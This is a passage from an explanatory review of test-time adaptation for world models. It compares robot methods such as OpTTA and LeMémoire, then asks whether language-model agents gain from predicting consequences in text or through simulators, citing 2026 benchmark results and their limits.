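An agent that updates its model on its own experience learns only the results of the actions it chose. Suppose the robot's model predicts that a centred push will bring the box 5 cm closer to the marker and a push on the right side 3 cm closer. Someone then moves the weight to the right, so that a centred push now gains 4 cm and a push on the right gains 8 cm. The robot pushes in the centre, observes 4 cm and corrects that estimate. Since 4 cm is still more than the 3 cm it predicts for the right side, it keeps pushing in the centre. Its predictions are now correct for every push it makes, but it never discovers that pushing on the right would work better.

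A neural network may change its estimate for one push when it learns about another, so the robot could escape by chance. But nothing in the training ensures this. Mete, Kalathil and Kumar (2026), in *Adapt for Planning, Not Just Prediction*, trace the problem to work in control theory from 1979 and adapt a remedy from 1982. Their method, OpTTA, trains the model on

prediction error + α × predicted cost of the candidate plans

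where α is positive and grows as the attempt goes on. The second term makes the model more hopeful about plans the agent is considering. In the example, it might raise the estimate for the push on the right above 4 cm. The robot then tries that push and observes 8. If the push had gained only 2 cm, the prediction error would have pulled the estimate back down.

The second term makes the model optimistic, which is the opposite of what uncertainty penalties do in offline learning. When Mete and colleagues reversed the term's sign to make the model pessimistic, success rates on two test problems fell to 32.7 and 60.7 percent. AdaJEPA reached 44.7 and 70.7 percent on the same problems.

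Across eight groups of changes, OpTTA raised the success rate by an average of 13.5 percentage points over the unadapted model, and AdaJEPA raised it by 6.9. Most of these groups change only the camera images. One group changes only the physics, namely the mass and damping of the maze agent. Success rates in that group were 85.6 percent without adaptation, 87.6 percent with AdaJEPA and 89.2 percent with OpTTA. Adaptation had little room to improve on the unadapted model there, so the result is weak evidence about changes as harmful as the moved weight.

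On TwoRoom, the task with two connected rooms, both methods lowered the agent's success rate. With distorted images, AdaJEPA reduced it from 61.0 percent to 57.6 percent, and OpTTA reduced it to 57.2 percent. It fell slightly even with normal images. Mete and colleagues do not know why, so engineers can't yet predict which tasks adaptation will harm.

### Remembering without retraining

LeMémoire adapts without changing any weights. After each action, the agent stores the action, the features before and after it, and the error of the original model's prediction. A *reader* network condenses all stored transitions into 16 numbers, the *dynamics code*, which the predictor receives as an additional input. This lets the predictor use earlier attempts to predict how this particular box will respond. In terms of the formula above, the code narrows down which worlds w are still probable.

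The model learns to use its memory by training on trajectories from thousands of simulated worlds. The designers must know which trajectories come from the same world, because a memory filled with transitions from other worlds would contain no information about the current one.

Pinon and colleagues tested it on *ShiftedWorlds*, a set of 82 changed or default worlds for three tasks. Some changes are within the training range, some are beyond it, some are of a kind not seen in training, such as a tilted table, and some combine two changes. The table gives success rates in percent for methods that use LeWorldModel, with an imitation policy for comparison. PhysiCalWorld also infers a code from experience, but it does so from a short exploration before each attempt.

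| Task and changes | Imitation | Many worlds, no memory | AdaJEPA | PhysiCalWorld | LeMémoire |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T, within range | 74.0 | 56.3 | 55.0 | 82.2 | **86.3** |
| Push-T, beyond range | 62.3 | 50.3 | 48.8 | 66.4 | **72.3** |
| Push-T, new kinds | 74.3 | 66.5 | 65.0 | 80.0 | **84.5** |
| Push-T, combined | 27.7 | 32.0 | 30.0 | 37.2 | **53.2** |
| Reacher, within range | under 3 | 49.9 | 51.9 | 54.4 | **80.5** |
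| Reacher, beyond range | under 3 | 18.3 | 15.3 | 15.0 | **28.9** |
| Reacher, new kinds | not tested | 14.1 | 14.7 | 16.1 | **35.7** |
| Reacher, combined | under 3 | 34.3 | 36.8 | 33.2 | **39.7** |
| Cube, within range | **93.9** | 87.3 | 87.4 | 86.1 | 86.4 |
| Cube, beyond range | 75.9 | 71.4 | 71.3 | 80.0 | **82.6** |
| Cube, new kinds | 61.6 | **66.4** | 66.2 | 63.4 | 61.4 |
| Cube, combined | 80.3 | 68.4 | 68.3 | 74.1 | **80.4** |

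On Cube, imitation scores 7.5 points higher than LeMémoire within the training range, and LeMémoire has the lowest score of the methods compared when the kind of change is new. The memory can only help the model recognise differences it learned to use in training, and swapping the arm's up-down and sideways commands may not resemble any of them. Even where LeMémoire scores highest, its success rate can be low, such as 28.9 percent on Reacher beyond the training range.

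The gain comes from what the memory contains. With memories from a different world, success on combined changes in Push-T fell from 53.2 to 19.8 percent, well below the 40.0 percent achieved with an empty memory. A single earlier attempt gave most of the benefit. In four of the Push-T worlds, the median error in predicting where the block would end up was 31 pixels with an empty memory, 12 after one attempt and 10 after 150.

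*Scaling to Adapt* (2026) reports a similar effect in a grid world. Its model was trained on individual changes to the dynamics and then tested on pairs of them. Accuracy rose from 31.6 to 69.3 percent when the model received 256 transitions from the new world, again without any change to its weights.

Neither result involves a robot that plans in the real world. Pinon and colleagues did test the memory on recordings of a real arm. It reduced prediction error for the wrist camera in 60 of 64 episodes, but by only 1.3 percent on average. The recordings come from different scenes, and nobody had deliberately changed the arm's dynamics, so there may have been little for the memory to correct.

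### Estimating the physics

If the designers know which physical quantities might change, the robot can estimate those quantities directly. Suppose the box leaves the gripper at 0.5 metres per second and slides to a stop. With friction coefficient μ and gravity g, it slides a distance of

d = v² / (2μg)

A slide of 6.4 cm means the friction coefficient μ is about 0.2, and a slide of 12.7 cm means it is about 0.1. The agent can therefore detect the wax and estimate its effect from one push, then use the new value for every later push at any speed.

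Peng and colleagues describe an earlier system of this kind, which estimates quantities such as mass and friction from recent states and actions and passes the estimates to a policy. They chose a memory instead because the quantities to estimate must be picked in advance, and the list may omit one that matters. If the robot can adjust only a single friction value, no setting will make the simulated box turn like a box with a hidden weight, so the simulation will still be wrong after the robot finds the best fit.

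PIN-WM, which Suliga and colleagues discuss, estimates inertia, friction and bounciness by adjusting a simulator until its motion matches the real motion. This works only if the simulator can represent the change. Suliga and colleagues' own simulator, for example, could not faithfully reproduce the cloth under half of the track, and they tested the cloth only on the real robot. Their correction succeeded there every time without any description of the cloth.

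### What each method requires

| Method | Experience after the change | Extra computation | Required in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Residual correction | Three attempts | 50 training steps after each attempt | A pretrained model |
| AdaJEPA | Starts with the first action | 0.01–0.03 seconds per plan | A pretrained model |
| OpTTA | Starts with the first action | 0.03–0.05 seconds per plan with small models, 2.3 with DINO-WM | A pretrained model |
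| JEPA-TTT | Up to 500 attempts | At most one training step per plan | A pretrained model and a network that scores states |
| LeMémoire | Mostly the first attempt | Too little to measure | Trajectories from thousands of worlds, grouped by world |
| Estimating physical quantities | As little as one push in simple cases | Fitting a simulator or running an estimator | The right list of quantities |

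For a robot that works in one factory for years, even 500 attempts may be acceptable. If every box has a different weight inside, only methods that work within the first attempt or two are of much use.

### When the old world comes back

A correction made for one set of conditions can cause errors under others. With the correction for the moved weight still active, Suliga and colleagues' simulated robot succeeded 54 percent of the time on the ordinary box, down from 85.3 percent before the correction. The model's original parameters are intact, so switching the correction off restores the old skill completely. To do this at the right time, though, the robot has to detect that the weight has been moved back.

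AdaJEPA avoids the problem by starting afresh in each attempt, so it has to relearn the same change every time. JEPA-TTT changes the predictor itself, and Zhang and colleagues did not test what happens when the old dynamics return. They did let the model continue training in an unchanged world, where its score fell from nearly 1.00 to 0.95 on Reacher and rose from 0.27 to 0.36 on Push-T.

A memory can go out of date too. Pinon and colleagues switched the world every 25 attempts without telling the agent. With all its past transitions in memory, LeMémoire succeeded 56.8 percent of the time, compared with 51.0 percent for the model without memory. When it read only the last 50 transitions, its success rate rose to 66.3 percent, and it took about nine attempts to recover after each switch. Discarding old transitions helps in a world that changes often, but an agent that returns to a familiar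 world then has to learn it again. The agent could use a signal such as the surprise described earlier to decide when to clear its memory.

### When the first failure is the last

All these methods learn from what happens after the change, so they work only if the robot and the box survive the robot's early mistakes. Suliga and colleagues' robot could fail its first attempts because turning the box badly did no harm. Suppose instead that the robot pushes the box near the edge of the table and takes 24 steps with the wrong model before it learns how the box moves. If each step has a 5 percent chance of knocking the box off, the chance that it falls during those steps is 1 − 0.95²⁴, or about 71 percent. Optimism increases the danger by making the robot try pushes it has no evidence for.

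Faster adaptation reduces the number of risky steps but can't reduce it to zero, because the first unexpected outcome happens before the robot has any evidence of the change. Protection against that outcome has to come from earlier preparation, such as randomised training, a plan that allows for the worst case, or the force limits and emergency stop that Pinon and colleagues recommend keeping.

An agent can also start cautiously and then adapt. The robot could begin with a gentle push in the middle of the table, where too long a slide does no damage, and approach the edge only after its predictions have proved accurate. The bicycle robot can't test its model this safely at riding speed, because it must already balance correctly to collect any data.

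## Do language-model agents that predict consequences face the same trade-off?

Suppose a language-model agent is buying a train ticket on a web page with two buttons, "Continue" and "Confirm", one of which charges the user's card. The agent can click one and see what happens, or it can first write down what it expects each button to do. As with the box-pushing robot, the prediction takes computation and helps only if it is right.

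The outcome depends mostly on where the predictions come from. Agents built on late-2026 models did better on both ordinary and difficult days when they could test their plans in a nearly exact simulator. Agents' own written predictions helped less reliably, and most of the older agents in one study did worse even with an exact simulator.

### Predicting in text

*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *text world model* for a world model that predicts text, such as a web page, a program's output or a user's reply. The predictions can come from the agent's own language model, a separately trained model or a program that the agent writes.

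A web agent usually proposes several actions, predicts the page that each would lead to, has a ranking model compare the predictions, and then clicks. In *DynaWeb* (2026), the world model receives the page's address, the action and a simplified text version of the page. The model reasons about what will change before writing out the next page.

A web page can run to thousands of *tokens*, the word fragments that language models read and write, but a click changes only a few elements. Many world models therefore predict only the change. This takes less computation, but the predictions lose quality faster than those in other formats as the agent plans further ahead. In text games, where the description of each state is short, models that predict the whole next state are right about 99 percent of the time. At that rate, if errors are independent, a 30-step simulation still has about a 26 percent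 chance of containing at least one error.

A mostly correct prediction can still be useless for choosing between actions. *Discriminative World Models for Web Agents* (2026) gives an example from a copy of Reddit, in which one world model described the result of a different action and another mostly repeated the parts of the page that the action did not change. The researchers trained their own model with a matching test. A judge sees the prediction and two real pages, one produced by the predicted action and one by an alternative, and has to pick the one the predicted action produced. Agents that used this model to choose actions completed more tasks.

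*Self-Simulation as Knowledge Restatement in LLM Agents* (Chen and Chen, 2026) cites WebDreamer, an earlier system that raised a GPT-4o web agent's success rate from 26 to 37 percent by simulating each candidate action. But an agent that simulates four candidates this way needs four predictions and four ratings before every click. Simulation can also replace real experience in training. In *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), agents that practised in a language world model did at least as well as agents that practised in the real environment.

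### What an agent gains from its own predictions

If the same model writes a prediction and then judges it, the prediction may contain nothing new. Chen and Chen tested this in ALFWorld, a text game about household chores. At each of 1,590 decision points, the model rated four possible actions, and a classical planner determined which was best. The researchers changed only the note attached to each action. These are the percentages of correct choices:

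| Note attached to each action | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.7 | 85.3 | 85.3 |
| The model's own prediction | 66.5 | 85.2 | 85.3 |
| Its prediction for a different action | 62.5 | 78.2 | 77.0 |
| The true outcome | 78.7 | 93.8 | 93.3 |

The models clearly use the notes, since true outcomes help and mismatched ones hurt, but their own predictions make almost no difference. Llama predicted that 86 percent of impossible actions would work, such as taking an object from a shelf it was no longer on. The two larger models recognised most impossible actions, but mainly the ones they would have rated last anyway. This resembles an ensemble whose networks all share an error. Predictions from a model with different knowledge can help. For example, Qwen's predictions raised Llama's accuracy by 5 points.

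Over whole games, Qwen's own predictions raised its success rate from 81.3 to 90.3 percent, about the same as with true outcomes (88.8 percent), although two thirds of the target objects it predicted were not there. With a note that only repeated what the agent had last seen at each place, the success rate was 87.3 percent. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from reminding the agent of what it has already seen. Gemma's success rate rose from 70.9 to 76.9 percent, but it had reached 77.6 percent by taking its first choice without rating alternatives.

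These are small open models in a game with fixed rules. A larger model may know more about its environment, but its predictions and ratings would still come from the same source.

### Agents that had a good simulator and misused it

An accurate simulator removes the problem of wrong predictions, but the agent still has to use it well. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (ACL 2026) let nine models try actions in an exact copy of their environment. The four agent tasks were crossing a frozen lake, navigating a building, moving objects with a robot arm and pushing boxes in Sokoban.

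| Model | Tasks in which it used the simulator | Success without access | Success with access |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27.5 | 27 | 22 |
| GPT-4o | 18.1 | 40 | 36 |
| GPT-5 mini | 61.1 | 41 | 43 |
| GPT-5 | 20.8 | 47 | 48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6 | 35 | 27 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66.1 | 42 | 38 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6.6 | 20 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 53.2 | 40 | 34 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 22.1 | 37 | 33 |

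Six of the nine models did worse with access to simulation, and only the two GPT-5 models improved. When the researchers required agents to simulate before acting, average performance fell on every task. Simulation errors can't explain this, because the simulated outcomes were correct.

Many agents simulated and replanned repeatedly without making progress, or misread the results. Success also fell as the number of simulations rose, though this may be because agents simulate more on harder tasks. For questions about images, the simulator was a video generator. GPT-5 never used it, and several other models used it less than 1 percent of the time. Agents that did use it often tried to confirm a single guess. If the guess was wrong, a vague request could produce a plausible picture that supported it. Qian and colleagues suggest that agents should simulate several competing guesses and compare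 them.

### A test with late-2026 models

*DynaDrive-Bench* (Hu, Li and colleagues, November 2026) reports a more encouraging result. Its agents manage a person's driving for a day in a simulated city, deciding when to leave, which route to take, and where to park or refuel. The test has 144 days, 50 of which are hard, meaning that a plan fixed in advance from forecasts fails or leaves too little energy for the next day's commute.

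The score compares a day's total time, lateness and spending with the total for a plan made with full knowledge of the day. Matching that plan earns 100, each additional 10 percent above its total halves the score, and an unfinished day earns 0.

In the researchers' method, *SimAct*, the agent writes up to four complete plans before it sets out and again whenever it departs from the plan. *SimAct* runs each one to the end of the day in a copy of the city, using typical traffic, forecasts and any incidents the agent has already seen. It then recommends the cheapest plan that completes the day, but the agent may choose another.

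| Model | Calm days, no simulator | Hard days, no simulator | Calm days, simulator | Hard days, simulator | Increase in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 44.1 | 27.4 | 64.0 | 59.6 | 3.1 times |
| GPT-6 Sol | 55.9 | 41.1 | 61.7 | 55.8 | 1.8 times |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 44.5 | 32.2 | 62.0 | 37.4 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 42.6 | 33.1 | 58.2 | 43.6 | 1.8 times |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 42.7 | 24.4 | 51.0 | 32.6 | 3.3 times |
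| GPT-6 Luna | 29.8 | 23.2 | 45.1 | 42.7 | 2.4 times |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.1 | 22.9 | 44.5 | 24.2 | 1.9 times |
| MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 16.2 | 13.1 | 35.3 | 22.5 | 1.7 times |

Simulation raised every model's score on both calm and hard days, so these agents did not have to give up performance on calm days to do better on hard ones. But the gap in scores between calm and hard days narrowed only for Opus, Sol and Luna. It stayed the same for Sonnet and widened for the other four models. The simulated city has no unannounced road closures or sudden changes to the user's plans, so it can't prepare an agent for them.

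The simulator also made most agents less punctual. GPT-6 Sol arrived on time for 93 percent of its appointments without the simulator and 75 percent with it. The simulator's recommended plans have the user leave later, which reduces waiting on arrival. The saved time raises the score more than the added lateness lowers it, although a hospital patient might consider punctuality more important.

Two features of the test favour the simulator. It is a copy of the city the agents drive in, so it is wrong only about events that nobody could have known in advance. It also ranks plans by the scoring formula, which the agents never see. In a separate test, the researchers ranked plans without the formula's weights, and more than half of the average gain remained.

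When agents had to write their own forecasts, GPT-6 Luna's overall score rose from 27.5 to 34.0, short of the 44.3 it reached with the full method, and DeepSeek's fell from 29.6 to 24.1. Forcing GPT-6 Sol to follow the recommendation lowered its score from 50.7 to 40.6, because the departure times it chose itself were better than the recommended ones.

Qian and colleagues found that agents rarely use a simulator and do worse when they must, but this may therefore no longer hold for current models. The two studies differ in more than the models, though. SimAct tests whole plans and recommends the best one, while Qian and colleagues' agents simulated one action at a time and had to draw their own conclusions. In the newer test, DeepSeek still often ignored plans that the simulator had shown to be cheaper when it was given no recommendation.

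The benchmark also gives an example of planning too close to a limit. The instructions allowed a small shortfall in the energy left for the next day. In runs without the simulator, both Claude models planned to use the whole allowance, which left no room for prediction errors, and they repeatedly exceeded it by a small amount. When the researchers deleted the sentence about the allowance, Sonnet's failures from this cause fell from an average of 6.3 to 2 on a set of 60 days.

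### Losing track of the present

A camera shows the box-pushing robot where the box is before each plan. A language-model agent often sees only the result of its last action and has to keep track of everything else. If its record of the situation is wrong, its next plan will be based on that error.

Song and Cai (2026), in *World-Model Collapse as a Phase Transition*, measured how an agent's written record of its situation fails. They built three tasks without randomness: moving objects between rooms and containers, finding a way through locked doors, and running software tools that need each other's outputs. At every step, the agent uses the record to choose an action and then updates the record. They varied how many things the agent had to track and how many conditions each action depended on.

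Success fell abruptly as the number of things to track grew. In the object task, Claude Haiku 4.5 always succeeded with 5 things to track and never with 20. A finer scan put its threshold at about 14, compared with 18.9 for GPT-4o mini, 15.6 for GPT-4o and 9.8 for Llama-3 70B. GPT-4o mini had a higher threshold than the larger GPT-4o, so the threshold does not simply rise with general ability.

In 71 to 78 percent of the failed attempts near the threshold, the agent's record became badly wrong before the agent tried an impossible action, typically two steps earlier. In the object task, Haiku's record agreed 84 percent with the true situation three steps before the first impossible action and 39 percent at the time of that action.

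Independent errors at a constant rate would produce a much gentler decline. If Haiku's true success rate with 5 things were 97 percent, and each thing had the same chance of going wrong, its success rate with 20 would be 0.97⁴, or about 89 percent. However, larger tasks may need more steps, and every attempt was limited to 40 steps. Song and Cai also chose the object task for their main experiments because success dropped steeply on it in a pilot, so success on other tasks may decline more gradually.

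The paper's latest version is from November 2026, but its models date from 2024 and 2025. Newer models may well be able to track more, so the thresholds may not reflect current limits. It is also unclear whether the decline would still be abrupt.

*From Task Solving to Robust Real-World Adaptation in LLM Agents* (Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, February 2026) tested models in a less orderly world. The agent has to collect three keys and open a door on a grid, but it sees only the cells around it, and some of what it sees is wrong. The rules change every 25 steps, the game moves the agent elsewhere every 50 steps, and the agent's actions become less reliable after 100 steps. GPT-5.2, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash won between 34 and 50 percent of games on a 6-by-6 grid and between 26 and 38 percent on a 10-by-10 grid. Qwen3-235B won one game out of 150.

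The ranking of the four better models changed with grid size, but each figure comes from 50 games. The standard error of the difference between the best and worst of them on the largest grid is about 9 points, so much of the change in ranking could be chance. The tests of single disturbances are weaker evidence still, with five games per setting, and in some of them noise or sudden relocation seemed to help. The agents had no simulator, so the study shows that current models struggle in a changing world, but not whether simulation would make them more or less robust. Running the same games with and without a simulator would help test this.

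### Writing the simulator as a program

A program can store the positions of 40 objects without losing any. It can also keep track of facts that no observation shows. In *EMPIRIC*, two glued blocks look the same whether or not the glue has set, so the agent's program counts how long they have been touching. The agent starts from an engine that already handles motion and contact, and adds what is missing, such as glue, wind or heating.

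The researchers tested this in September 2026, using Claude Opus 5 for every agent. They ran each agent five times on each of five simulated tasks, with a limit of 10,000 to 20,000 real steps per run. A run counts as solved only if the agent completes both the practice tasks and a final test with a new arrangement.

| Agent | Runs solved, out of 25 |
|---|---|
| No simulator supplied | 16 |
| Physics engine and scene supplied | 14 |
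| Writes its own simulator from scratch | 16 |
| EMPIRIC | 25 |
| EMPIRIC without automatic fitting of unknown quantities | 20 |
| EMPIRIC without explicit uncertainty | 21 |
| True physics supplied | 25 |

EMPIRIC generally needed fewer real steps too. On every task, it solved 60 percent of its runs within a lower limit on real steps than any of the three baselines that reached that rate. But it again required more computation. A typical run took 107 minutes and 162 model turns, compared with 64 minutes and 115 turns for the agent without a supplied simulator.

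The agent that wrote its simulator from scratch could also read and test its code, but it solved no more runs than the agent without a supplied simulator, so an explicit program was not enough by itself. EMPIRIC's advantage seems to come from combining a sound physics engine with added mechanisms and careful estimates of what it doesn't know. Several of the other agents failed when they applied what they had seen to a new arrangement, such as when they treated a curved row of dominoes like a straight one. A domino hit at an angle may turn instead of falling forward.

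Explicit uncertainty helped most where mistakes were permanent. In a task that involved releasing balloons to lift a box, EMPIRIC solved all five runs, while a version without automatic fitting solved two and a version without explicit uncertainty solved three. In all five failures, balloons burst on the ceiling. In one, the agent relied on a prediction that left 15 millimetres of clearance, although its earlier predictions had been off by more than that. In the water-heating and fan tasks, where cautious actions worked well enough, both reduced versions solved every run, sometimes in fewer steps.

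The researchers also tried EMPIRIC on a real robot with a fan and two dominoes of unknown mass. After two gusts, EMPIRIC predicted that one domino would slide 10.1 centimetres, give or take 2.3, and the domino slid 9.9. This single demonstration provides little evidence of how often the method would work outside a simulator.

Some errors are easier to repair in a readable program than in a neural network. The agent can replay its recorded actions, find the step where the prediction went wrong, and change the rule for glue without touching the rule for gravity. But a program that reproduces every recording may still be wrong about untried actions, and a planner can exploit those errors too. The final tests changed the arrangement of objects but not the physics, so they don't show how quickly EMPIRIC would notice a different glue. It would have to see a prediction fail first, and that failure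 may do damage that can't be undone, such as the loss of a balloon.

Programs also simulate some environments better than others. Li and colleagues list many code-based simulators for games, software and physical tasks, but none for conversations with people. The ticket-buying agent could write a program that calculates the fare after a discount, but it would have to guess whether the seller will agree to a refund.
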